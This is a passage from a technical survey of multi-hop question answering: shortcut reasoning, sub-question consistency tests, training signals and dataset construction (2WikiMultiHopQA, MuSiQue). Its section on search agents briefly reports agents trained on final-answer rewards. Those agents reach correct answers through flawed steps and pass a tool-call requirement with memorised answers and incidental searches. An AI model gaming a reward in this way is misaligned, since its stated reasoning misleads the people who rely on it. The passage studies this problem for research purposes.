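| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9% | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0% | 18.6% | 22.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5% | 11.9% | 14.8% |

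DFGN got 58.1% of the whole questions right (the sum of the first four rows). In 35.1 of those 58.1 points, it got at least one sub-question wrong (9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5). Its *failure rate* is therefore 35.1/58.1, or 60.4%, compared with 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

Some of these failures are only differences in wording, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". Tang and colleagues therefore also counted an answer as right if its F1 was above 0.8, or if it was above 0.6 and one of the two strings contained the other. The containment requirement excludes answers like "World's Best Defender", which scores 0.67 against "World's Best Goalkeeper", because neither string contains the other. This *partial matching* lowers the failure rates to 48.9%, 38.4% and 38.9%.

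Only about half of DFGN's failures look like shortcuts. A model that skips the first step should get the whole question and the second sub-question right but the first sub-question wrong, as in the *True Lies* case. In the rest of its failures, DFGN missed the second sub-question, which has the same answer as the whole question and already includes the answer to the first. That sub-question should be easier than the whole question for a model that matches words, so these failures look more like sensitivity to phrasing. If we count only failures that fit the shortcut pattern, the failure rate is 31% for DFGN, 30% for DecompRC and 33% for CogQA.

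Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, gave the same examples to two stronger models, HGN and their own system, PCL. PCL first learns single-hop questions from SQuAD, then keeps what it learned in a frozen part of the network while it trains on HotpotQA. By their figures, the failure rate is about 42% for HGN and 41% for PCL, though HGN's rate is approximate because its total differs by three points between two of their tables. The pattern of results that a shortcut predicts still makes up 29% of correct answers for both models. Nearly all the improvement over DFGN came from fewer mistakes on the second sub-question.

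### Which step goes with a right answer

The eight-way table also lets us compare how often a reader gets each sub-question right when it answers the whole question correctly and when it doesn't. This calculation is not in Tang and colleagues' paper. DFGN gets the first sub-question right in (23.0 + 9.7)/58.1 of the cases where its answer to the whole question is right, and in (4.9 + 17.0)/41.9 of the cases where it is wrong.

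| Reader | First sub-question right, if whole right | First sub-question right, if whole wrong | Second sub-question right, if whole right | Second sub-question right, if whole wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 56% | 52% | 70% | 20% |
| DecompRC | 61% | 59% | 80% | 17% |
| CogQA | 61% | 56% | 84% | 20% |

DFGN does only four points better on the first sub-question when it answers the whole question correctly than when it doesn't, a gap that chance could produce in a sample of this size. If DFGN depended on identifying the film to find the year, the gap should be much larger. Its success on the second sub-question is closely associated with success on the whole question, as one would expect if it went straight to the last step.

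The contrast overstates the evidence that models skip a step, because the second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question. Accuracy on the two would rise and fall together even in a model that went through both steps. The first sub-question has a different answer, usually in a different paragraph. With partial matching, the gap on the first sub-question also widens, to between 7 and 11 points. Getting the first step right is therefore weakly connected to getting the final answer right, and part of that connection may only reflect that some texts are easier to read than others.

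### Other reasons to miss a step

A reader may also get a sub-question wrong because it has rarely seen questions of that form. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, point out that Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune their readers on sub-questions. Ho and colleagues wrote sub-questions for the steps of comparison questions about dates, such as who lived longer. Before fine-tuning on these sub-questions, HGN found the dates with an EM of 95 but scored only 53, about chance, on yes/no questions about which of two dates comes first. After fine-tuning, it scored 100.

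HGN may have learned to compare dates during fine-tuning, so its perfect score does not prove that it could do so before. Failure at a step even after fine-tuning is better evidence that a reader lacks a skill. NumNet+, a reader designed for arithmetic, learned to subtract years with an EM of 94 but reached only 36 F1 on subtracting full dates.

Bridge sub-questions should differ less from a HotpotQA reader's training data, because the *train-easy* part of that data is mostly single-hop. Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) found some support for this in *Break, Perturb, Build*. They automatically altered HotpotQA questions, in some cases by removing a step. A BERT reader trained on HotpotQA lost 80 to 90 points on some new yes/no questions but still did well on the shortened questions, which Geva and colleagues suggest may be because of *train-easy*.

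Their result seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' failure rates, but they gave the model only the two gold paragraphs, so a distractor like the paragraph on *True Lies* could not have misled it.

Connected reasoning in reverse order could also explain the *True Lies* example. The whole question mentions Guns N' Roses, but the first sub-question doesn't. A reader could start from the band, find *End of Days* in the paragraph on the song, and then check that Schwarzenegger plays a detective in it. The same reader might still choose the wrong film when the question leaves out the band. Tang and colleagues' test cannot distinguish this reasoning from a shortcut.

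Flawed sub-questions are a smaller concern. Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) note in *Ask to Understand* that when sub-questions are cut from the text of the original question, it is hard to keep them fluent and true to its meaning, especially if the original is complex. Tang and colleagues corrected their sub-questions by hand, which should have removed most of these flaws.

A study of models that had trained on sub-questions removes the worry about unfamiliar form. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, fine-tuned two models that write out their answers. UnifiedQA answers from memory. RAG reads passages, and for each step Jiang and colleagues gave it one that contained the answer and one that did not. Both models trained on whole questions and their sub-questions from ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset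 that builds complex questions out of simpler ones. The share of whole questions that each model got right depended on which steps it could answer:

| Steps answered correctly | UnifiedQA | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85% | 88% |
| Only the second | 46% | 75% |

RAG thus answered three quarters of the whole questions correctly when it got only the last sub-question right, and success on the second step again mattered more than success on the first. Some of this has a legitimate cause. Many first sub-questions in this dataset ask for a list, such as every country the Niger flows through, and a model that leaves one out is marked wrong. The whole question asks only which country on that list has the smallest calling code. The answer is Mali, so a model that omits Guinea can still reach it by sound reasoning.

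Jiang and colleagues also had each model give both an intermediate and a final answer to the whole question, then asked it the sub-questions in turn, inserting its answer to the first into the second. RAG's two intermediate answers agreed 80% of the time and its two final answers 65%. For UnifiedQA, the figures were 51% and 36%. This comparison has an advantage over failure rates because it counts a model as consistent when it makes the same mistake both times. But agreement on the intermediate answer does not show that the model used it to find the final one.

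### Right steps, wrong answer

Conversely, a model can answer both sub-questions correctly and still get the whole question wrong. When asked who directed the film about Morrie Schwartz's living funeral, HGN answered "Mick Albom". When asked the sub-questions separately, it correctly named the film, *Tuesdays with Morrie*, and the director, Mick Jackson.

When a model answers the full question correctly but gets a sub-question wrong, this suggests that it found a way around that step. When it answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the full question wrong, this suggests that it can find each fact but cannot combine them. Among the questions for which DFGN answered both sub-questions correctly, it got the full question wrong 18% of the time (4.9 out of 27.9). The share was 9% for DecompRC, 12% for CogQA, 7% for HGN and 4% for PCL. PCL rarely made this second kind of error, but it still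 got a sub-question wrong in two fifths of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. A single consistency score would hide the difference between the two kinds of error.

Like the failure rates, these shares depend on how strictly the wording of answers is matched. DFGN's falls from 18% to 10% with partial matching. The second sub-question also states the bridge entity, so a model may answer it easily and still fail to work out that entity from the longer question. Work on language models calls a similar share the compositionality gap. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* reports that a prompted Llama-2-13B showed this kind of failure more often than the other on Tang and colleagues' examples.

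Jiang and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure by training RAG only on single-step questions. It then answered 60% of the first sub-questions and 69% of the second, as well as before, but its score on whole questions fell from 60 to 34. When the training set also included pairs of sub-questions placed one after the other, that score rose to 54. The model may have learned to carry an answer from one step to the next or become used to longer questions.

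### Writing out the steps

Another way to check the steps is to require the model to output them. In *R4C*, Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) argue that supporting facts are too coarse for this, because a sentence often states several facts and the answer depends on only one. They had crowd workers write three *derivations* for each of 4,588 HotpotQA questions. A derivation is a list of facts in the form (entity, relation, entity), such as (Malfunkshun, is, a rock band).

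The scoring method compares a model's derivation D with a reference G by pairing their facts so that the wording matches as closely as possible, then rating each pair from 0 to 1. If the ratings add up to c, precision is c/|D| and recall is c/|G|, where |D| and |G| are the numbers of facts. A model that writes three facts, rated 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8 against a reference of five, has a precision of 1.9/3 = 0.63 and a recall of 1.9/5 = 0.38. The best match among the three references determines the model's score.

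Inoue and colleagues tested only simple rules, not trained models. For each correct supporting sentence, one rule kept the article's title, the main verb and one phrase after the verb. It scored 55.4 F1, while people scored 75.6. The rule doesn't combine facts, so a score in the fifties is weak evidence of reasoning. Newer benchmarks such as *Omanic* (2026) evaluate large language models step by step.

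*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* later trained readers to produce such facts along with their answers. On the HotpotQA questions from *R4C*, one reader picked exactly the right supporting sentences for 75% of questions but got the whole derivation right for only 6%. It had only 3,671 training questions and a very large set of possible relations, so the 6% figure probably understates what a reader could learn.

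The same paper also tests whether getting the facts right helps a reader answer the question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers replaced each bridge question with one of its sub-questions and reversed each comparison question. A reader trained on answers and facts answered 32.7% of the 12,576 new questions correctly. It got the underlying facts right for 6,851 of them and answered 32.8% of those correctly, so it was no more likely to answer correctly when it had the right facts. For a sub-question such as who the father of Charles of Valois was, the corresponding fact, (Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France), contains the answer. For the reversed comparisons, which make up nearly half the set, the facts supply only the things to compare, so a reader could get them right and still choose the wrong answer.

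## Why training on final answers teaches the shortcut

An end-to-end reader's loss is the same whichever route it takes to the answer. If a reader gives a probability of 0.9 to both the start and the end of "pygmy chimpanzee", its loss is −2 ln 0.9, about 0.21, whether it first worked out that the animal is a bonobo or just looked for an animal with a former name. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights a little at a time, strengthens whatever produced those probabilities, so it strengthens the shortcut as readily as the two-step route.

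Training teaches a model the first step mainly through questions on which the shortcut fails. If the text gave former names for two animals, a model that matched only the last step would have to divide its probability between them. With 0.5 on the correct start and 0.5 on the correct end, its loss would be 1.39, which it could lower by finding out which animal the reserve protects. Questions that the shortcut already answers change the model very little. The correction at the network's output is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct position, so it is fifty times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. Min and colleagues estimated that only 27% of HotpotQA's bridge questions need both paragraphs. They sampled the development set, which is harder than the training set, so the share in training is probably lower.

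### When skipping steps scores higher

*MuSiQue* compares the two routes with a short calculation. Suppose a model performs any step correctly with probability p when it has the answers to the earlier steps, and with probability r, which is no higher than p, when it doesn't. If the steps succeed independently, the model completes a chain of k steps with probability at most p^k. If it skips to the last step, it can succeed with probability up to r, however long the chain is. Combining facts gives the higher score only if r < p^k. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7:

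| Steps in the question | All steps (0.9^k) | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

So adding steps to a question makes it harder to answer by combining facts without making the shortcut less accurate. Weaker readers also gain more from skipping steps. With r still at 0.7, a reader with p = 0.8 would score only 0.64 by combining two steps, less than the 0.7 it would get from the shortcut. Guessing the second-to-last step and then performing the last one doesn't help either, because it succeeds with probability r × p, which is lower than r.

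The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. If they always failed together, on the same difficult texts, a chain of any length would succeed 90% of the time. Tang and colleagues' sub-question results allow a rough check. DFGN correctly answered 54.6% of the first sub-questions and 49.3% of the second, so if the steps were independent, it should have answered both for 26.9% of the examples. It answered both for 27.9%. For CogQA, the expected figure is 31.6% and the actual figure is 30.3%. Independence is a good approximation for these two models, at least on two-step questions.

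Using a single average r is a more serious simplification. Suppose p is 0.9 and a reader can answer the last step alone with probability 0.9 on three quarters of two-step questions and 0.1 on the rest. The average r is 0.7, which is below 0.81, so by the formula, combining facts scores higher. But a reader that took the shortcut on the easy questions and combined facts on the others would score 0.88, compared with 0.81 for one that always combined facts. It would have to tell the two kinds of question apart, perhaps by checking whether the text offers several candidates. A low average r can therefore still leave an incentive to take the shortcut on most questions.

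Even if combining facts can reach a higher score than the shortcut, training may not produce a model that does it. The calculation compares the scores of two finished strategies, but gradient descent changes a network gradually. A shortcut that lowers the loss early leaves less loss to drive further learning. In some experiments on synthetic facts, models learned to combine facts only long after they had fitted their training data.

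### Separating three explanations

Models might fail to combine facts because the data don't require it, because the training signal omits the steps, or because the architecture can't carry them out. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one factor and holding the other two fixed. There is already strong evidence for the data explanation. Single-paragraph models do well on HotpotQA, and training on misleading paragraphs raised the 2018 baseline's score on such paragraphs by 11 points with the same network and loss.

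Jiang and Bansal changed both the architecture and the training signal. Their two-step model has a *control unit*, which computes a set of weights over the words of the question at each step. For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, the weights should fall on "father of Kasper Schmeichel" at the first step and on "voted by the IFFHS in 1992" at the second. The answer loss does nothing to make this happen, so they added another target: after the first step, the model has to mark the bridge entity in the text. They then removed each addition in turn and measured EM after ordinary training:

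| Model | Original text | With fake paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-step model | 47.68 | 34.71 |
| Without the control unit | 46.12 | 32.46 |
| Without bridge-entity training | 43.31 | 31.80 |
| Without either (the one-step baseline) | 42.32 | 26.67 |

The model with bridge-entity training scored 4.4 points higher on the original text and 2.9 points higher with the fakes. Jiang and Bansal conclude that supervising the intermediate step is important for learning to reason in steps, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that supervision. The version without bridge-entity training also used separate attention layers for the two steps, while the full model shared one set of weights.

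The results also fit a weaker conclusion, that bridge-entity training made the model a better reader in general without teaching it to rely on the bridge entity. The full model scored higher on both tests than the version without that training, but fake paragraphs lowered its score by 13.0 points and the other version's by 11.5. If the full model had learned to rely on the bridge entity, it should have lost less. The two-step architecture seems to have helped more against the fakes, since the one-step baseline lost 15.7 points. But that advantage disappeared when all the models trained on fakes. The two-step version without bridge-entity training then scored 37.37 on text with fakes, and the one-step baseline scored 37.65.

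### Training on the reasoning as well as the answer

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* kept the architecture fixed and varied only the training signal. Its reader uses BigBird, a pretrained model for long texts, and learns up to three tasks at once: finding the answer, marking the supporting sentences, and naming the relations between entities. A text that mentions N entities gives N(N − 1) ordered pairs to classify. The loss is a weighted sum:

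L = λ_sent L_sent + λ_ent L_ent + λ_ans (L_start + L_end + L_type),

where L_type is the loss for classifying the answer as a span, "yes", "no" or missing.

Training on all three tasks raised answer F1 from 77.9 to 79.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 66.4 to 69.4 on the small set of HotpotQA questions from *R4C*. These gains are modest, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA neither extra task changed the score much by itself.

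The extra tasks also made the reader rely less on a sentence's position. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, the needed sentence is often the first in its paragraph, especially for comparison questions, so a reader can learn to look there. To disrupt this cue, the researchers added a sentence to every paragraph, either an unrelated one or a bland one such as "*Title* is a nice film". With an unrelated sentence, EM fell by 13.4% for the reader trained only on answers, 8.9% for the reader trained on all three tasks, and 7.7% for the reader trained on answers and entity relations but not supporting sentences. On the small HotpotQA set, where the position cue is weaker, the results were inconsistent, and in one test the reader trained on all three tasks lost more than the reader trained only on answers.

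Relying on a sentence's position is a different fault from skipping a step. The extra tasks did not help on the sub-questions and reversed comparisons, where exact match (EM) fell by 48.5% for the answer-only reader and by 53.6% for the reader trained on all three tasks.

The researchers suggest three reasons. The extra task has a different form from a question, the relations leave out the final comparison, and the model ignores the order of the facts. The last limitation also applies to supporting-fact training, since neither loss rewards a model for using one fact to find another.

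### Whether the network needs a graph

Graph networks were the main architectural answer to multi-hop questions. Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, tested one by rebuilding DFGN on top of RoBERTa and then removing the graph. In the graph, each entity in the text is a node. Two nodes are connected if they have the same name or occur in the same sentence. At each step, entity i updates its vector with a weighted mix of its neighbours' vectors, and the weight of neighbour j is

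α_ij = exp(β_ij) / Σ_k exp(β_ik),

where β_ij is a learned relevance score and k runs over the neighbours of i. If every node were a neighbour of every other, this would be ordinary *self-attention*, the operation by which models such as BERT and RoBERTa let each word draw on all the others. The graph only adds a rule about which entities may exchange information, and a network might learn such a rule without help.

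| Joint F1 on HotpotQA | With graph | Without graph |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained along with the rest | 73.93 | 73.78 |
| RoBERTa frozen | 63.75 | 59.76 |

Removing the graph made almost no difference when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on HotpotQA. When RoBERTa was frozen, removing the graph lowered the score by four points, but replacing it with two ordinary self-attention layers recovered the full loss, with a score of 63.82. Shao and colleagues also found that some parts of the pretrained model already link entities to one another, as the graph was meant to do.

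These results show that a reader doesn't need a graph to score well on HotpotQA. They don't show whether a graph helps a reader combine facts, because that help would hardly raise its score on a dataset full of shortcuts. Guo and colleagues reported similar DiRe results for graph networks and plain BERT, so letting information pass between paragraphs is evidently not enough to make a reader use it. None of these experiments suggests that self-attention prevents a reader from combining facts in its input.

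### Subtracting the shortcut

Guo and colleagues tried to change what the reader learns without adding annotations. Their method, *counterfactual multihop QA*, divides the text into one paragraph s and the remaining paragraphs c, and runs the same reader F on the question q three times:

1. F(q, s, c) reads the whole text.
2. F(q, s, c*) reads s, with paragraphs from other questions in place of c.
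3. F(q, s*, c) reads c, with a damaged copy of s.

In training, the prediction is the sum of the three outputs minus a constant b, which the model learns as an estimate of what it would guess without combining anything:

F(q, s, c) + F(q, s, c*) + F(q, s*, c) − b.

When answering a question, the reader uses only F(q, s, c) − b. For the Cold War question, the run on only the India paragraph can give "India" a high score by matching keywords. The sum is then nearly right, so training does little to teach the run on the whole text the same match, and that run should learn what the partial runs cannot provide.

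Two details weaken this reasoning. One network produces all three outputs, so whatever it learns in a partial run is also available in the full run, and subtracting a constant doesn't remove it. The method also leaves more than 86% of the paragraph s intact, because it selects only 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and leaves a tenth of those unchanged.

The arrows show F1 before and after Guo and colleagues applied the method to four readers. Lower DiRe scores mean less disconnected reasoning.

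| Reader | Normal answer score | DiRe score, answers | DiRe score, supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

Only BERT shows a large effect on supporting sentences. The effect on answers is small for BERT and XLNet, and DFGN's disconnected score rose by almost four points, more than its normal score did. HGN improved most on the probe but lost 2.4 points on the normal test. In a further experiment with BERT, the training sum included only one of the two partial runs, and the DiRe score for answers rose from 47.5 to 50.2 or 48.8, depending on the run. Guo and colleagues explain that a model with one shortcut blocked can still use another, which suggests why partial fixes disappoint.

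### Training each step separately

Explicit decomposition makes the intermediate answer a required output. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable*, built a system of three separately trained modules for 2WikiMultiHopQA:

1. A relation extractor finds the entity that the question starts from and the relations to look up.
2. A reader answers the resulting sub-questions in order, starting each new one from the answer to the one before.
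3. A comparator handles comparison questions by deciding which of two answers fits.

The system scored 74.5 F1 on answers, compared with 38.5 for DFGN. That gap overstates the value of decomposition, because the system's reader used a larger pretrained model than DFGN did. Two years later, the BigBird reader trained end to end on answers alone scored 77.9 on the same development set. The system still has the advantage of showing its chain of facts, which matched the annotated chain with an F1 of 70.3.

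Answering step by step helps even less on HotpotQA. In *Locate Then Ask*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained a reader to find the supporting sentences for one step at a time. A separate model turns those sentences into a sub-question, another answers it, and the sub-question and its answer become input to the next step. This reader scored 82.42 F1 on the test set, while HGN, which answers in one pass using a large pretrained model, scored 82.19. Where one-pass readers can use shortcuts, a system that does the steps has little room to score higher. MuSiQue, a dataset built to block shortcuts, is a fairer test of such systems.

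A system with separate steps can also learn to ignore them. Wang et al. trained all the steps together so that later steps could correct earlier mistakes, and deliberately included some wrong supporting sentences in the training data. This makes the system more robust, but if the last step can recover from a wrong intermediate answer, it depends less on having the right one.

### Final answers made from solved steps

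A recent alternative uses the steps only to produce better final answers for training. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3.5, an open language model, in versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on 1,024 single-step questions from MuSiQue with correct answers. They then ran three rounds, on 512 questions each of two, three and four steps. In each round, the model answered the annotated sub-questions in order, inserting its own earlier answers, and its last answer became the training label for the whole question. They then trained the model to give that answer without the sub-questions. For comparison, they trained a control version on the answers the model gave to the whole question in one go.

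The table shows the share of MuSiQue development questions that the 9-billion-parameter model answered exactly right in one pass, before and after the three rounds. The last column is for the model before those rounds, with the sub-questions supplied at test time.

| Steps | Before | After | Before, with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.1% | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 50.3% | 55.7% |
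| 4 | 38.3% | 51.5% | 43.9% |

The control made little progress and ended 17 points lower on average. The obvious reason is that its labels were worse. In the first round, 65.2% of the labels made from sub-questions were correct, compared with 53.2% of the control's direct labels. Accuracy on four-step questions rose during the first two rounds, before the model had trained on any four-step questions.

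The model in these rounds trained on whole questions and final answers, so models can sometimes improve on multi-step questions without being trained on the steps. The choice of questions also matters, because MuSiQue offers fewer shortcuts than HotpotQA. But Shin and colleagues did not test their models with some paragraphs removed or with only one paragraph at a time, so some of the gain may come from better matching on the last step.

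Their labels also show that p^k can greatly underestimate final-answer accuracy. For four-step questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the individual steps was 87%, 75%, 72% and 61%, which multiply to 28%, but 70.5% of the final labels were correct. In 36.8% of all labels, the final answer was right although at least one step differed from the annotated answer. Some of these differences are only in wording, because the scoring accepted alternative forms of the final answer but not of the steps. The model also saw the whole question again at the last step, so it could recover from an earlier mistake and produce a correct label from a faulty chain.

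When no shortcut is available, a model rewarded only for its final answer can fail to learn anything. In another experiment, Shin and colleagues gave a small model a string and five functions to apply to it in order. The model had already learned chains of one and two functions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct result taught it nothing about chains of five, because it never produced a correct result to be rewarded for. After the model trained briefly on labels built step by step, 77% of which were correct, the same reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 19.2%.

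### Search agents rewarded for the answer

Search agents face this problem over more steps. Search-R1, a widely copied recipe, trains a language model to alternate between reasoning and searching. It rewards the model only when the final answer exactly matches the reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) warns that this reward doesn't measure the quality of the intermediate steps and may lead to unfaithful reasoning, in which the steps don't support the answer.

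*PRO-Step* (2026) measured how often that happens, using 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Of Search-R1's correct answers, 33.3% followed at least one flawed intermediate step. The study's own method scores individual steps and trains the model on pairs of attempts, one preferred to the other. When the researchers chose the preferred attempts by final answer alone, 19.8% of them contained flawed steps, and 40.3% of the trained model's correct answers came from attempts with flawed steps. When they used the step scores, only 10.7% of the preferred attempts were flawed, and the trained model's share was significantly lower than that of either of the other two models. The two training runs used the same attempts and settings, so the difference comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. But a flawed step isn't always a skipped one, and a model may also reach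 the answer from memory after a poor search.

Scoring the steps raised F1 by 3.0 points over Search-R1 on HotpotQA and by 5.6 on MuSiQue. The larger gain on MuSiQue is consistent with steps mattering more where there are fewer shortcuts, though agents that search for their own text don't face the same distractors as models that are given it.

Other recent methods put a value on intermediate facts. *OASES* (2026) rewards each search by how much it improves the agent's ability to answer the question:

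reward for search t = α(γ_t − γ_(t−1)),

where γ_t measures how answerable the question is after search t and α sets the weight. In one two-step example, finding the key entity raised γ by 0.334 and the next search raised it by 0.333. This gives a bridge entity credit of its own, much as Jiang and Bansal's extra target did, but only to the extent that it brings the answer closer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) instead builds the annotations into the data. It provides 14,000 questions with their sub-questions, the order in which these depend on one another, and the source passages, so that a reward can check which facts a search recovered.

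Requiring an agent to search is a weaker safeguard. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an agent receives a reward only if it has made at least two successful tool calls, such as web searches. According to the system's report, an agent can still pass with a memorised answer and some incidental searching, because the rule doesn't check whether the answer depends on the search results.

*Dr. Free* (2026) changes the training questions, not the reward for answering them. One model writes multi-hop questions for the agent to train on. That model earns a reward only if the correct answer is more likely given the full evidence than given any of a set of shortcut contexts, each of which leaves out part of the evidence. The reward grows with this margin, up to a cap of 3, and protects only against the shortcuts in the set.

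## Building questions that need every step

Training a model on final answers does little to teach it to combine facts if it can answer most of the training questions without doing so. Researchers have therefore also tried to change the questions. The HotpotQA team relied mainly on its question writers to make sure that each question required both source paragraphs.

Alternatively, a dataset builder can take two single-step questions, or two facts from a database, where the answer to one appears in the other, and join them into a two-step question. The builder can then test the parts and discard any question that can be answered without both. Two widely used datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, are built this way. 2WikiMultiHopQA generates questions from a database and checks them with rules about which names appear in which paragraph. MuSiQue joins existing single-step questions and checks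 them with trained models.

### Questions generated from a database

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose 192,606 questions combine facts from Wikidata with the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles. There are four types:

| Type | Number | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" | Find the distributor, then its founder |
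| Comparison | 57,989 | "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" | Look up two dates and compare them |
| Bridge comparison | 40,160 | "Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet?" | Find two directors, look up their birth dates and compare them |
| Inference | 7,478 | "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" | Find his mother, then her father |

For a compositional or inference question, a program picks an entity e, follows one Wikidata relation to a bridge entity e1, and follows a second relation to the answer e2. It keeps the chain only if the paragraph about e mentions e1 but not e2, and the paragraph about e1 mentions e2. It then fills in a template to write the question. The compositional questions alone use 799 templates.

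Inference questions rely on logical rules, such as

father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ paternal grandfather(a, c).

The team took such rules from a program that mines them from databases, checked them by hand and kept 28. A question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter mentions neither step, so the reader has to know that a paternal grandfather is a father's father. The 7th Earl's paragraph names the 6th Earl as his father, and the 6th Earl's paragraph names the 5th. The team rejected some plausible rules because the first paragraph would already contain the answer. For example, a person's birthplace and the country it lies in usually give the person's nationality, but most biographies state the nationality anyway.

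The team used software to replace the names in HotpotQA's 17,456 comparison training questions with labels, then wrote the comparison templates from the results. They left out any template that would produce a question answerable from one paragraph under Min and colleagues' classification.

Each question also comes with its chain of facts as *evidence triples*, such as (7th Earl of Exeter, father, 6th Earl of Exeter). These are more precise than HotpotQA's supporting sentences because they identify the bridge entity and both relations. The 2018 HotpotQA baseline, extended to produce the triples, scored only 14.9 F1 on them. People scored 78.8 on a sample of 100 questions, counting the best of three attempts at each. The team thinks much of the difficulty comes from people and places with several names.

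The name check can fail because a paragraph may mention someone without stating the relation. Wikidata records Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, a human rights activist. Her paragraph contains his name, but only because she heads the Hrant Dink Foundation. The team removed many such cases, but still found a mismatch in 8 of 100 training questions they checked by hand.

### Testing whether the chain is necessary

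To measure the dataset's difficulty, the team trained the 2018 baseline on it. The baseline scored 40.95 F1, compared with 58.54 on HotpotQA. To measure whether the questions need several steps, they used a one-paragraph BERT. It scored 55.9, which was 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA, and they concluded that their dataset ensures multi-hop reasoning.

The second result doesn't support such a strong conclusion, since 55.9 is a high score for a model that cannot combine paragraphs. The way the team split the data also weakens the evidence. They ran a single-hop model over all the questions, always testing it on questions it had not trained on, and it averaged 86.7 F1. The 154,878 questions it solved, 80% of the dataset, all went into the training set, and the development and test questions came from the rest. The 55.9 is therefore presumably the score of a one-paragraph model on questions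 that an earlier one-paragraph model had failed.

A single-hop model must have solved some of the questions by lucky guessing, because 31% of all the answers are "yes" or "no". Even so, the questions it solved make up 92% of the training set. Training on 2WikiMultiHopQA therefore rewards combining facts even less than training on HotpotQA, where the team judged about a fifth of the training questions to be mostly single-hop.

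The rules prevent a model from finding the answer in the first paragraph, but HotpotQA's main weakness was that a model could find it in the last. In the La La Land question, if the text mentions only one company with a founder, a model can answer without using the information about the film. The team tried to prevent this by choosing distractors about the same type of entity as the gold paragraphs. But Min and colleagues had already found that a one-paragraph model recovers most of its score when it is trained on such distractors.

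### The MuSiQue condition

Trivedi and colleagues, who designed the DiRe probe, built a dataset that tests the last step directly. *MuSiQue* starts from a HotpotQA question about the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* and the satirical novel for which that author is best known. It has two sub-questions:

1. Who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*? (Kurt Vonnegut)
2. What satirical novel is Kurt Vonnegut best known for?

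If we blank out Vonnegut's name, the second sub-question becomes "What satirical novel is [blank] best known for?" The text mentions only one person who is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer this without answering the first sub-question.

To turn this into a general test, Trivedi and colleagues represent a multi-hop question as a graph. Each sub-question q_i, with answer a_i, is a node, and an edge runs from q_j to q_i if q_i contains the answer a_j. Let M be a strong trained model and C the text. The question satisfies the *MuSiQue condition* if

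- M(q_i with a_j blanked out, C) ≠ a_i for every edge from q_j to q_i, and
- M(q_i, no text) ≠ a_i for every sub-question.

The Vonnegut question has one edge and fails the first part. The paper contrasts it with a question that asks only which novel an author is best known for, using a text that mentions three people best known for novels. With the author's name blanked out, the second sub-question has three possible answers, so a model has to find the right author to choose between them.

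The second part of the condition keeps a model from answering from memory. Even with good distractors, a model that remembers who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect* doesn't need the first paragraph. A question that satisfies the condition for one model M may therefore fail it for another that knows more or guesses better.

### From single questions to chains

Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset in eight steps:

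1. They collected single-step questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. Small error rates add up when questions are joined, so they dropped any question for which none of five large models gave an answer with even partial overlap with the reference.
2. They paired questions when the answer to the first was a named entity that the second mentioned. Three automatic checks tested whether both mentions referred to the same thing. Crowd workers later rejected only about 8% of the pairs.
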